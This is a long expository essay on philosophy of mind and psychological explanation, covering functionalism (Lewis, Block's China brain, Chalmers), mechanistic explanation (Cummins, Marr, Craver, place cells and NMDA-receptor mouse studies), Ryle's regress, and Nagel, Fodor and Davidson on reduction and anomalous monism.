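Putnam and Fodor argued in the 1960s that different physical states can realize the same type of mental state, which philosophers call multiple realization. *What Psychological States Are Not* (Block and Fodor, 1972) starts from the observation that, as far as anyone knows, different organisms are often in the same type of psychological state. An octopus may feel pain although its nervous system is laid out quite differently from ours. If "pain" *meant* the firing of certain human neurons, it would be a contradiction to say that an octopus without those neurons was in pain. It isn't a contradiction,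 and biologists can investigate whether it is true, so the definition fails even if octopuses turn out to feel nothing.

Place and Smart are harder to refute because they offered a discovery, not a definition. Their opponents need examples of creatures that could really be in pain but share no suitable physical state. As Block acknowledges, it isn't enough for the creatures to be made of different materials, because very different things can share a physical magnitude. Wood and metal, for example, can have the same temperature because their molecules can have the same average kinetic energy. Block challenges identity theorists to name a physical property that *every* possible realizer of a state like S2 would share, and it is hard to think of one.

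The identity theorist can retreat to saying that pain is one neural state in humans and another in octopuses. But then something other than their physical type has to make both states instances of pain.

### Lewis's detective

David Lewis thought that what they share is a causal role, and he worked out how to turn this into a definition. He illustrated the method with a detective who tells people in a drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, Z received a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they understand the names because the story tells them what each of the three did. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum.

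Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, proposed that mental terms work like the names "X", "Y" and "Z" in a story that identifies its characters only by what they do. For mental terms, the story is everyday psychology, which consists of platitudes about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily movements cause one another. Lewis included only platitudes that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does, because he thought the meanings of words are common knowledge too.

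A very small everyday psychology might have three platitudes:

1. Rain falling in front of a person's open eyes tends to make them believe it is raining.
2. Cold, wet clothes tend to make a person want to stay dry.
3. If a person goes outdoors believing it is raining and wanting to stay dry, the two states together tend to make them put up an umbrella.

Let B be believing it is raining, let W be wanting to stay dry, and let T[B, W] be all three platitudes joined by "and". Replacing the mental terms with variables gives T[x, y]: rain in front of open eyes tends to cause x, cold, wet clothes tend to cause y, and x and y together tend to make a person who goes outdoors put up an umbrella. T[x, y] contains no mental words. The remaining words only have to be ones that people could understand before they learned the theory, and needn't be about observation. Lewis stressed this in *How to Define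 Theoretical Terms* (1970), which set out the method for scientific theories in general.

Putting "there are an x and a y such that" in front produces what logicians call the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after Frank Ramsey:

∃x ∃y T[x, y]

Lewis strengthened this to say that exactly one pair of states fits, and defined the mental terms as names for the members of that pair. With ι read as "the", the definition is:

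⟨B, W⟩ = ι⟨x, y⟩ T[x, y]

For a theory with any number of new terms, Lewis wrote this as t = ι**x** T[**x**], where **x** stands for a whole list of variables and t for the matching list of terms. The definition of belief can also stand by itself:

B = ιx ∃y ∀u ∀v (T[u, v] ≡ (u = x ∧ v = y))

In words, believing it is raining is the state that, together with another state, forms the only pair of which the three statements are true.

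The behavioural definitions of the belief and the desire were circular because each had to mention the other state. Lewis avoids this by defining both at once. Similarly, the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 together determine that x is 7 and y is 3, though neither equation alone determines either value. Someone who believes it is raining but likes getting wet is also no longer a counterexample, because she is in B but not W, and the third platitude predicts umbrella use only for people in both states.

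A theory this small would not pick out one pair. Rain also causes a state of the retina, which helps to cause the belief and, through the belief, the use of the umbrella, so the retinal state fits the description of x as well. Adding the platitude that people come to believe it is raining when they hear drops on the roof would exclude the retinal state. Lewis expected the full set of platitudes to rule out other unwanted candidates in the same way. He compared a term whose theory fits several sets of states to "the moon of Mars", which names nothing because Mars has two moons, and a term whose theory fits none to "the moon of Venus". To allow for false platitudes, he required only that *most* of them be true of the states.

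### Is it what the words mean?

In one story, a prehistoric genius invented beliefs and desires to explain people's movements. Lewis called the story a myth, but adopted the working hypothesis that mental terms mean what they would mean if it were true. He hadn't tested the hypothesis, but he offered one piece of evidence. The platitudes about mental states sound true by definition, and many philosophers have found behaviourism at least plausible. Both facts make sense if mental words get their meanings from a theory that links mental states to behaviour.

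Block objected that even if platitudes relate every mental term to the others, it doesn't follow that we can remove all the mental terms together. Suppose that pain is by definition the cause of worry, and worry by definition the effect of pain. Someone could accept both statements, he argued, and still deny that "pain" means merely the cause of *something*, which is all that remains when a variable replaces "worry".

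Block is right that it doesn't follow. Lewis needs the further claim that people use mental words as names for whatever fits the theory, and he didn't test that claim. Using the full set of platitudes helps him, because a description as thin as "the cause of something" would apply to almost anything. But a richer theory doesn't show that speakers use mental words this way.

### The role and its realizer

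The causal role of B is the pattern of causes and effects that the theory gives it. The realizer is the state that plays this role in a particular creature, perhaps the activity of a certain group of neurons in Ann's brain. Lewis used the distinction to derive the identity theory:

- Believing it is raining is the state that plays role R. (This comes from the meaning of the words.)
- Neural state N is the state that plays role R. (This would come from physiology.)
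- So believing it is raining is neural state N.

Lewis replied that the identity follows from the two premises, whereas Place and Smart's lightning example might suggest that scientists choose to identify two things because it makes their theories simpler. The argument also shows how an answer to the question of meaning can contain no physiology even though using it requires some. If Ann's belief is N, it can cause her to put up an umbrella, which a mere tendency to put up umbrellas can't do.

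Lewis used "belief" and "pain" as names for the states that play certain causal roles, and he allowed that different states might play those roles in different species, or even in different people. Putnam preferred to identify pain with the property of being in *some* state that plays the role, a property that a human and an octopus can share. Both views are forms of functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is.

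Functionalists also disagree about whether common sense or scientific psychology should specify the causal roles. The Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong, whom Lewis quotes, held that the concept of a mental state is primarily that of a state "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". He and Lewis looked for the roles in common sense. Fodor left them to scientific psychology, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes his view as "psycho-functionalism". Only the common-sense version offers definitions of everyday words, because a role that psychologists have yet to discover can't be part of what "belief" means now.

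The scientific version still has advantages over the common-sense one. Drinkers easily recognise the taste that tannin gives wine, but there are no platitudes about what that taste typically causes. If two sensations are both this obscure, a common-sense definition can't distinguish their roles. Block also imagined surgeons who take brains out for cleaning and keep them in radio contact with their owners' bodies. If an accident destroyed one of the bodies, its brain might go on thinking much as before without moving any limbs. A psychologist can treat nerve signals as the relevant outputs, but a common-sense definition can refer only to limb movements.

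### The nation of China

In his best-known objection, Block supposed that someone could write out your mind as an enormous version of the vending machine's table, with a line for every combination of internal state and input. He imagined the government of China giving each of its billion citizens a two-way radio and one line of the table. Satellites display a letter that stands for the current state. When an input arrives, the citizen whose line matches that input and the displayed letter sends a signal to an artificial body and has the letter changed. For an hour, the system reacts to every input as you would.

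If having a headache is just being in a state with the right place in the table, the system has a headache whenever you would have one. Block thought there was reason to doubt that the system has any mental states, and especially that it feels anything.

Some object that the system would run too slowly to hold a conversation. Block answered that we might meet intelligent beings whom we could understand only through time-lapse films. Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that Paul and Patricia Churchland raised a different objection, that China has too few people. They calculated that an adequate table would need at least 10^30,000,000 people, and China has about 10^9. Block can reply that he needs only a possible case, and Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, agree that the story makes sense even though nobody could carry it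 out. But the number does weaken the intuition, because anyone who pictures a billion people with radios and feels sure that the system isn't in pain is picturing far too small a system.

One could fairly object that a lump of grey tissue doesn't look capable of feeling a headache either. Block agreed, but pointed out that we know from our own case that brains can have feelings, and we don't know this about crowds with radios. He added that the system's winces aren't good evidence of pain, because its designers built it to wince when you would.

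In 1967 Putnam had already tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can be made of parts that could feel pain themselves, so a swarm of bees wouldn't count as one sufferer. Block replied by imagining people smaller than electrons who fly spaceships in formations that behave exactly like atoms of carbon and oxygen. If you ate food grown from this matter for a few years, your body would be made mostly of spaceships, but there is no reason to think you would stop feeling pain.

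David Chalmers gave a different reply in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons a few at a time with parts that do the same job. Since your functional organisation stays the same, you go on insisting that your headache is as bad as ever. If the final system feels nothing, then either the pain vanishes suddenly when one small part is replaced, or it fades while you sincerely deny that it is fading. Chalmers found both implausible but didn't claim that either is contradictory, so his argument counts against Block's verdict without refuting it.

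The case against functional accounts of belief is much weaker. Two people might conceivably have the same functional organisation even though red things look to one the way green things look to the other. But if one believed it was raining and the other believed it was dry, the difference would sooner or later affect what they did, so it is hard to see how their organisation could be the same. Block accepted that a system of little men that followed the *scientific* psychology of human beings would have whatever states that psychology covers, and he expected these to include beliefs.

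### Too much or too little

But a definition based on human psychology may exclude too many creatures. Block described Martians who trade with us, watch our films and study our philosophy journals. Psychologists from the two planets then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. For instance, Martians might store little and calculate a great deal, while humans do the reverse, a difference like the one between the two adding devices. If believing requires human psychology, the Martians have no beliefs, even about the films they watch. Block called this error chauvinism. He called the opposite error, attributing minds to things that lack them, liberalism, and argued that every version of functionalism commits one or the other.

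The same dilemma affects the description of inputs and outputs. If the outputs have to be movements of arms and legs, an intelligent snake can't count as having a mind. If they can be anything at all, a rich enthusiast might manipulate Bolivia's finances until credits, debits and rates of growth were related to one another in the same way as his own perceptions, actions and thoughts. Block took it as given that this would not give the Bolivian economy a mind.

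Functionalists could try to take the causal roles from a universal psychology that covered every creature with a mind. Block conceded that this would solve the problem if such a science were possible, but he argued that its founders would have to decide which creatures to study before they had a theory of what minds are. He granted that other sciences begin with rough, everyday categories and improve them, and that psychologists might do the same.

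The Martians are less of a problem for Lewis's common-sense roles, since Martians fit the platitudes about as well as we do. But a suitably organised crowd also fits them, which may be acceptable for belief but is much harder to accept for pain, where Feigl had already found the difficulty.

### Which mechanism plays the role

A functional definition does require a creature to have certain inner states. By Lewis's definition, someone who puts up umbrellas at all the right times still doesn't believe it is raining unless she has distinct inner states with the right causes and effects. The adding device that carries has a state that arises when a column adds up to ten or more and raises the next column's total by one. The stored table gives the same answers, but nothing in it plays that role.

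A definition by causal role doesn't specify what physically plays that role. A carry might be a lever in one calculator and a voltage in another, and the definition of a carry fits both. Similarly, we can infer from the platitudes about rain and umbrellas that some state of Ann's plays the role of the belief, but not where in her brain that state is, how many neurons it involves, or how the sight of rain produces it.

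Scientific psychology can fill in some of these details, but Block thought that it too would reach a limit. He described a computer with only two basic instructions, one that adds 1 to a stored number and one that subtracts 1. A programmer can explain how it multiplies by showing the program that combines these instructions, but she would need the wiring diagram to explain how it adds 1.

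## How does a mechanism explain a mental capacity?

Psychologists often explain a mental capacity by breaking it into simpler ones, much as a programmer explains how a computer multiplies by showing which simpler operations its program combines. The philosopher Robert Cummins described how such explanations work and when they are worth having.

### Simpler capacities in the right order

Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), contrasted two ways of explaining why something has a disposition. One is to apply a general law, such as Archimedes' principle, which holds for stones as well as corks. A cork held under water rises when released because it weighs less than the water it displaces, and by Archimedes' principle the water therefore pushes it up with a force greater than its weight.

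There is no comparable law about things that make cars. A car factory can make them because each worker or machine on the assembly line can do one small job, and they do these jobs in an order that ends with a finished car. Cummins called this kind of explanation functional analysis. It breaks a capacity into simpler capacities and shows how they fit together, as a flow chart does. He later applied it to perception and thought in *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* (1983).

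On this account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to the capacity being analysed. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helps the blood carry oxygen round the body, so pumping is the heart's function in an explanation of that capacity.

Some analyses explain very little because the parts do much the same thing as the whole. An example is analysing the noise of the circulatory system into the noises of its parts, with the heart supplying the beat. Cummins thought an analysis more informative when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind, so that most of the explanation lies in how they are organised. The explanation of how the carrying device adds meets this standard, because looking up a single-digit sum in a table doesn't require the ability to add.

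### From flow charts to parts

A flow chart can describe a process that would produce a capacity without describing the one that actually produces it. Someone who knew only that a device gives the right sums could draw one chart in which it adds by carrying digits and another in which it looks up the sum in a table of 10,000 answers. In *Explanations in Psychology* (1965), Fodor held that a complete psychological explanation therefore needs both a functional and a mechanistic analysis. The functional analysis specifies internal states by what they contribute to behaviour, and the mechanistic analysis identifies the structures in the nervous system that make these contributions.

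Fodor compared explaining a mental capacity to explaining a car engine. Something has to open the valves at the right moment, so a functional analysis of the engine includes a valve lifter. In many engines this is a camshaft, a rotating shaft with bumps that push the valves open. Someone who knows only that there is a valve lifter doesn't know how the valves open. Tracing every movement of the metal isn't enough to understand the engine without also knowing that the camshaft is there to lift the valves.

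*Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver 2002) reports that neuroscientists sometimes dismiss functional analyses as "boxology" when they identify no parts. They want a mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver 2000) defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, the entities include the two cells, the molecules of a chemical transmitter and the receptors they fit. The activities include releasing, diffusing and binding. Organisation matters too, because the transmitter would never arrive if the cells were too far apart. If nobody knows which activity leads from one stage to the next, the explanation has a gap.

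Machamer and colleagues took their examples from neurobiology and molecular biology, and left open whether their account also fits cognitive mechanisms.

### Marr's three levels

In his book *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr connected the functional and physical sides. He thought that to understand a system that processes information, we must find out what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what material carries out that procedure. He called these the levels of computational theory, representation and algorithm, and hardware implementation.

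One of his examples was a supermarket cash register. It adds prices, and addition is the right operation because of how we expect shopping to work. A customer's bill shouldn't depend on the order in which she puts her goods on the counter, and if she buys nothing, she should owe nothing. The register might add in decimal digits, as children do on paper, or in binary. Either procedure could run on gear wheels or on transistors.

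The two adding devices compute the same thing by different procedures, so they match at Marr's computational level but differ at his algorithmic level.

### Testing whether a part belongs

Not everything inside an animal contributes to everything it does. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for whether a part's activity is a component of the mechanism for some performance. The activity is a component if experimenters can alter the performance by changing the activity, and can also alter the activity by changing the performance. If neither change has an effect, the activity is irrelevant to the performance. If only one does, the activity may still be a component, but the test can't settle whether it is.

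Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), give the example of a roundworm that backs away when someone taps its head. Experimenters can tap the head and record whether a certain touch neuron fires. They can also remove the neuron and see whether the worm still backs away, or stimulate the neuron and see whether the worm backs away without a tap.

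Michael Baumgartner and other critics saw a problem with the idea of changing a part by changing the whole. The neuron's firing is part of the worm's response, so it can't also be an effect of that response. David Lewis illustrated the general point by noting that speaking a whole sentence can't cause the speaking of its first half. Craver and colleagues answered by describing the experiments more exactly. The experimenter causes the tap, then the neuron fires, and then the worm retreats. Together, the experiments test whether the firing lies on the causal path from the tap to the retreat.

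*Rethinking interlevel experiments* objects that this reduces a component to an intermediate cause. That may be a problem for a general theory of parts and wholes, but identifying the intermediate causes still explains how the worm retreats.

Craver and colleagues also require the part to be doing the same thing in each experiment. Suppose a tap makes the neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, and an experimenter makes the worm retreat by making the neuron fire steadily at 80 impulses a second. These results wouldn't show that the bursts contribute to the retreat, even though the neuron could be described as "activated" in both cases.

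### How a mouse finds a hidden platform

Rodents' memory for places shows how these pieces fit together. In a task that Richard Morris devised in the early 1980s, an experimenter puts a rat or mouse into a pool of cloudy water that hides a platform just below the surface. The animal starts from different points round the edge, so a fixed series of turns won't get it to the platform. It has to learn where the platform is in relation to things it can see around the room.

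In Marr's terms, the animal computes a direction to the platform from what it sees. Its procedure may use something like a map. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, while rats moved through a maze. Some of these neurons fired in bursts whenever the rat entered a particular place facing a particular direction. Neuroscientists now call them place cells. The areas they respond to overlap and together cover the animal's surroundings. By 1993 researchers could record from 70 to 150 hippocampal cells at once and work out a rat's path from the recordings.

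These experiments prompt navigation and record the cells' firing, which is only half of Craver's test. As Craver points out, something else might cause both the firing and the successful navigation. The cells would then be like a speedometer needle, which moves with the car's speed but doesn't cause it.

The other half of the test came from experiments on synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Donald Hebb had suggested in 1949 that memories form when two connected neurons are active together and the synapse between them becomes stronger. Synapses in the hippocampus can strengthen in this way and stay stronger, an effect neuroscientists call long-term potentiation.

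A molecule called the NMDA receptor may explain why both neurons have to be active for the synapse between them to strengthen. The sending neuron releases glutamate, which opens a channel in the NMDA receptors on the receiving neuron. Magnesium ions block this channel while the receiving neuron is inactive. When the receiving neuron is active, the ions leave the channel and calcium flows in, starting the chemical changes that strengthen the synapse.

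If mice store the platform's position by strengthening synapses like this, mice without the receptors should have trouble learning it. Mice that lack the receptors everywhere die soon after birth, so in 1996 Joe Tsien, Susumu Tonegawa and their colleagues bred mice in which an enzyme removes a gene needed for the receptors only in a region of the hippocampus called CA1, and only some weeks after birth. The mice grew up without obvious abnormalities. Their CA1 synapses no longer showed long-term potentiation, and they were poor at learning where the hidden platform was. When the experimenters took the platform away, normal mice searched mainly where it had been, but the altered mice did not. They could still learn tasks that didn't depend on remembering a location, so they hadn't lost the ability to learn in general.

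Thomas McHugh and colleagues recorded from place cells in these mice. The cells still responded to places, but less precisely than in normal mice, and cells that responded to similar places fired in a less coordinated way. Craver stresses that the researchers changed molecules and then looked for effects at four levels: molecules, synapses, the hippocampal map and the behaviour of the whole mouse. These levels are related as parts to wholes, as a synapse is to the hippocampus. Marr's levels are not, since a procedure for adding isn't part of the sum it computes.

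The evidence doesn't fit Craver's test perfectly. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky detected cells firing, whereas Tsien's group removed receptors, so the two experiments concerned different activities. A later result also made it less clear what the receptors do. In 2012 David Bannerman and colleagues studied mice that lacked them in much of CA1 and in a neighbouring region. These mice learned the position of a hidden platform as well as normal mice, but did worse when the pool had two identical markers and only one was at the platform. Bannerman's group concluded that the receptors help an animal choose between competing memories but aren't essential for storing the location. So researchers can have good evidence that a part matters to a performance and still be wrong about what it contributes.

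### Ryle's regress

Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* that explaining all intelligent action by prior thinking, some of it unnoticed, leads to an infinite regress. The explanation is tempting because people do sometimes think before they act, though nobody supposes that a mouse thinks through the principles of navigation before it swims.

Suppose that Ann acts intelligently in taking her umbrella only if she first considers what to do. She can do this well or badly. For example, she might dwell on the colour of the umbrella and forget the forecast. If considering the matter intelligently also required earlier considering, and so on, she would have to finish an endless series of considerations before she could take the umbrella. So it must be possible to act intelligently without any prior intelligent operation.

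One of Cummins's illustrations has the same problem. He explained that someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe, because no step requires special skill. This explains how she can bake the cake, but following a recipe also takes intelligence, which needs explaining too.

Fodor's reply, which Tanney sets out, relied on a comparison with computers. A computer can follow instructions in a programming language by translating them into machine language. It doesn't have to translate the machine language, because engineers have built it so that each machine instruction causes the right operation. Fodor thought that people think in an innate inner language, and that the brain is built so that the physical events in it have the right effects without any further rules for interpreting them. Daniel Dennett defended a similar solution, in which the imagined workers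 inside the head become stupider at each stage until simple machinery can replace them.

Tanney answers that this would show at most that such inner operations are possible, not that intelligent action requires them. She also denies that the built-in processes are cases of following a rule. As a child she put a cup of milk into oatmeal cookie dough and wondered why the consistency was wrong. She could see her mistake from the recipe, which called for one tablespoon. People can misread a rule like this or apply it in the wrong situation. A circuit can't make such mistakes, because it does what its construction makes it do unless it breaks. In Tanney's view, if anyone is following rules here, it is the designer. The designer usually gets the rules by studying what people already do, just as Aristotle could write down rules of reasoning only because people were already reasoning.

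Tanney is right that blocking the regress gives no evidence about what happens inside anyone's head. But a psychologist needs to show only that a certain operation occurs in the people or animals she studies, not that intelligence always requires it. She can look for evidence of the operation by interfering with their parts. If one wrong entry in an adding device produces the 199 errors described earlier, that is good evidence that the device carries digits, whether or not we call this following a rule.

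### The purchasing power of a penny

Tanney also thinks that psychologists who look inside the head may be looking in the wrong place. She imagines an anthropologist from Mars who wonders why a penny can buy things and takes one to his laboratory. He won't find the source of its purchasing power by examining the metal, although its size and weight do matter, since it wouldn't work in a gumball machine without them. Even a credit card, which has a chip full of information, can buy things only because of banks and the economy around them.

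She suggests that the same may be true of the fit between people's beliefs and their actions. We attribute beliefs to people to make sense of what they do, so the beliefs we attribute tend to match their actions. Similarly, many games of chess end in checkmate because checkmate is the goal of the game.

The comparison with the penny is most convincing for powers that something can lose without changing internally. If a government withdraws a coin from circulation, the coin loses its purchasing power, though the metal stays the same. But if we put a trained mouse and an untrained one into the same pool, with the same view of the room, only the trained one will swim straight to the platform, so the difference in memory must come from something in the mice.

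Beliefs are a harder case. Even if we attribute beliefs to make sense of behaviour, doing so works much better for Ann than for a roulette wheel. Something about Ann has to explain the difference, and her brain is an obvious place to look.

### Can part of a brain believe something?

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker raised a related objection to claims that the brain, or some region of it, believes, decides or interprets things. They argued that such words apply only to a whole person or animal. They called applying them to a part the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Ann can show that she believes it is raining by taking an umbrella or by saying so, but nothing her hippocampus does would count as showing that *it* believes this. Bennett and Hacker therefore thought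 that "Ann's hippocampus believes it is raining" is meaningless rather than false, and that no experiment could support it.

Dennett had made a similar distinction in 1969. Personal-level explanations concern what people do, and sub-personal explanations concern how their brains make it possible. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* (2002), he gives the example of a man who learns that his account is overdrawn and concludes that the bank is storing a quantity of "anti-cash" for him. But his bank statement describes what the bank is disposed to do, such as how much it will pay out and what it will charge. He can understand this without knowing anything about the machinery that tracks his account.

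In his reply to Bennett and Hacker, Dennett agreed that only whole people believe things in the full sense. But he defended attributing a reduced form of belief to parts of the brain, provided that the parts are less intelligent than the person whose abilities they explain. Engineers describe computers this way, which helps them design and repair the machines.

Dennett's proviso deals with the regress, but accepting it means granting Bennett and Hacker's main claim about the ordinary meaning of "believes". This does little harm to mechanistic explanation. A wing can't fly by itself, but it helps to explain how a bird flies. Neuroscientists can likewise say that a place cell fires when the rat is in one corner of the maze without saying that the cell *knows* where the rat is. If they do say that a brain region "decides", they haven't explained anything until they find out what the region does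 and describe it in simpler terms.

Dennett also thought Ryle was too confident that discoveries about the brain would explain little about what people do. He suggested that Ryle might have been right if brains were as simple as banks.

### Which capacities does the objection cover?

Tanney's objection has little force against mechanistic explanations of finding one's way, recognising faces, remembering a telephone number or doing mental arithmetic. These capacities also depend on a person's surroundings, but experimenters can keep these the same and look for internal differences.

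It has more force for capacities that depend on what other people do. To make a promise, Ann needs memory and language, and studies of her brain may help explain both. But her words commit her to something only because she and others share the practice of promising. Someone who studied her brain and ignored that practice would make the Martian's mistake.

The objection also applies to the standards by which we judge a performance. Suppose the carrying device stores 14 as the sum of 7 and 8. This explains why it prints 84 for 47 + 38, but nothing in the device explains why 84 is a mistake. Rational action, Tanney's main example, needs both kinds of explanation. Neuroscientists might discover how Ann's expectation of rain leads her to take an umbrella, but they would need more than facts about her brain to explain why taking it is sensible.

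## Can something be explained by mechanisms if its name cannot be defined?

Researchers bred mice without NMDA receptors in one part of the hippocampus and learned something about how mice remember a place, without defining "remember" in terms of receptors. But their results had to be about memory as well as receptors, so something must connect the word with the physiology. Philosophers disagree about how close this connection has to be. If it must be a definition, then no mechanism can explain anything whose name nobody can define in physical terms, and on the evidence so far that includes belief and pain.

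### Baking soda and bridge principles

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, gave the best-known account of such connections in *The Structure of Science* (1961). On his account, psychology would reduce to physiology if psychological laws followed logically from physiological ones. But psychological laws contain words like "remember", which physiological laws don't, so the deduction needs extra premises that link the two vocabularies. Philosophers call these premises bridge principles or bridge laws.

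Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives the example of cooks who know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate (NaHCO₃), the sour taste with the presence of hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. Sodium bicarbonate reacts with hydrogen ions to produce carbon dioxide, so the cooks' law follows from chemistry.

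Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, set out the general pattern in symbols. Let S₁x mean that x is a mixture of baking soda and something sour, and S₂x that x gives off the gas in the bubbles. Let P₁x and P₂x be the chemists' descriptions of the same mixture and the same gas. If → means "brings about", the pattern is:

- Cooks' law: S₁x → S₂x
- Bridge laws: S₁x ↔ P₁x and S₂x ↔ P₂x
- Chemists' law: P₁x → P₂x

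The bridge laws in this example aren't definitions, since chemists had to discover the formula of baking soda by analysis. Nagel allowed that a bridge law might hold because of what the words mean, because scientists had adopted a convention, or as a matter of empirical fact. So even on this demanding model, a reduction doesn't need definitions.

Fodor added that bridge laws must state identities, not just correlations, because a dualist can accept correlations too. On his reading, each event of adding baking soda *is* an event of adding sodium bicarbonate.

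### Wampum, dollar bills and cheques

Fodor's main argument was that explanation by mechanisms doesn't need bridge laws either. His example was Gresham's law, the economic generalisation that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other.

To reduce this law to physics, someone would need a physical description that fits every monetary exchange. Some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), others dollar bills, and others a signed cheque. Fodor granted that an immortal physicist, looking back after the end of the world, might compile a description that fitted them all. But it would be a huge list of alternatives joined by "or", and it would fit only the exchanges that had happened. A law must also cover exchanges that could have happened, including ones in currencies nobody ever invented.

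There would also be no reason to expect physical laws about the things on such a list. Fodor compared being on the list to being moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. Many things have that property, and it is not mysterious, but no science has laws about the things that have it.

Each monetary exchange is still a physical event that obeys the laws of physics, whether someone hands over beads or moves a pen. Fodor used the term "token physicalism" for the view that every event the sciences deal with is a physical event. He distinguished it from the claim that every kind of event the sciences mention is a physical kind. He thought psychology was probably like economics, since mental states, like monetary exchanges, can be realized in many ways.

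He concluded that philosophers had misunderstood the purpose of reduction. Its main purpose, he wrote, is "to explicate the physical mechanisms whereby events conform to the laws" of sciences such as psychology, and a scientist can do that without matching psychological kinds to physical ones. Suppose that people who decide to take an umbrella generally take one. The decision might be one type of neural state in Ann and another in Ben, and each state might cause an arm to move through a different physical process. A physiologist could trace both processes and thereby explain why Ann and Ben both conform to the generalisation.

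She could also explain why it sometimes fails. If Ann is so exhausted one morning that the neural state doesn't lead to any movement, the psychological generalisation has an exception, but no physical law does. Fodor thought that allowing for such exceptions was an advantage of his view. If strict bridge laws connected psychology to physics, psychological laws would have no exceptions either, and they plainly do.

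Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticises the view, common among philosophers, that multiple realization refutes reductionism altogether. He takes reductionists to hold that physics can explain every law of the other sciences and every occurrence that those sciences can explain. Fodor's point about mechanisms is compatible with much of this, since he expected physical laws to connect each realizer of a decision with its effects.

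"Monetary exchange" has no *physical* definition, but an economist could perhaps define it by what people do with money and what they expect in return. His example therefore shows that mechanisms can explain things that have no definition in the vocabulary of physics, but not that they can explain things that have no definition at all.

### Davidson's three premises

Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), began from a more radical claim, that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical, and used it to argue that mental events *are* physical. He had three premises:

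1. At least some mental events are causes or effects of physical events. If someone sank the *Bismarck*, for instance, then perceptions, calculations and decisions helped to cause the sinking.
2. Whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

These claims seem to contradict one another. If Ann's decision causes her arm to move, a strict law covers the decision and the movement, and that looks like the sort of law Davidson says doesn't exist.

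He removed the appearance of contradiction by distinguishing events from descriptions of them. "The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79" and "the cause of the destruction of Pompeii" describe the same event. A law about volcanoes might apply to that event when a geologist describes it by the pressure and temperature of the magma, but there is no law about causes of the destruction of Pompeii. One event causes another however we describe them, but a law applies to events only under suitable descriptions.

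Ann's decision causes her arm to move, so the two events have some descriptions that fit a strict law. Davidson held that no strict law contains mental terms and that only physics could supply strict laws, since too much from outside the mind affects what happens in it. So the decision has a description in physical terms, which is all he meant by calling an event physical. The argument applies to every mental event that has a physical cause or a physical effect. Davidson called his position anomalous monism. It is monism because it holds that there is only one sort of event, and anomalous because it holds that mental events, described as mental, don't fall under strict laws.

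The premise that there are no strict laws about the mental needs the most defence. Davidson pointed out that attempts to define beliefs by behaviour always bring in another mental condition, as the umbrella definition did. He thought that even if we found a behavioural description that fitted all and only the people with a certain belief, we would have no good reason to think it did.

He explained this by comparing beliefs with lengths. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If measurements of three rigid rods broke this rule, we would doubt the measurements, or wonder what "longer" was supposed to mean. The rule is part of what makes length measurable. Similarly, we can attribute a belief to Ann only as part of a pattern of beliefs, desires and actions that makes her reasonably consistent. Physicists can describe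 her brain without having to portray it as reasonable. As we learn more about Ann, we may have to revise what we say she believes to keep the pattern sensible, and no fixed link between beliefs and brain states can allow for every revision.

Davidson still thought that mental characteristics depend on physical ones, so that two events can't be alike in every physical respect and differ in some mental respect. He used an analogy from logic to show that this dependence, which philosophers call supervenience, doesn't guarantee that mental terms can be defined in physical ones. In a consistent formal language that can express enough arithmetic, we can pick out any individual true sentence by its spelling, but Alfred Tarski proved that no description of spelling written in the language itself picks out exactly the true ones. Davidson warned against taking the analogy too far, because he had no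 comparable proof about the mind.

Davidson's view of explanation is less encouraging than Fodor's. He wrote that physical science can't explain mental events as a class, though it can explain a particular one if we know which physical event it is. The explanations we usually want relate a person's action to her reasons, and he thought physical laws have no place in such explanations.

This conclusion seems too strong for the mechanisms that neuroscientists study. It would follow if explaining a type of mental event required strict laws, but the explanation of how mice find a hidden platform relies instead on regularities that hold for most healthy mice under laboratory conditions. Davidson allowed for rough generalisations connecting the mental and the physical, and thought they could support claims that one event had caused another. Most mechanistic explanations consist of rough generalisations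 about parts and their organisation. His argument has more force against a physiologist who claims to have explained why an action was *reasonable*.

### Translation and dependence

The British philosopher Margaret Boden drew the distinction between meaning and mechanism more directly. In 1970 many philosophers held that purely physical systems can't have intentionality (states that are about something). Boden, in *Intentionality and physical systems*, separates two claims within this view. She accepted that nobody can translate psychological language into physiological language, but rejected the claim that when a psychological explanation of behaviour is appropriate, no underlying causal account can also explain it adequately.

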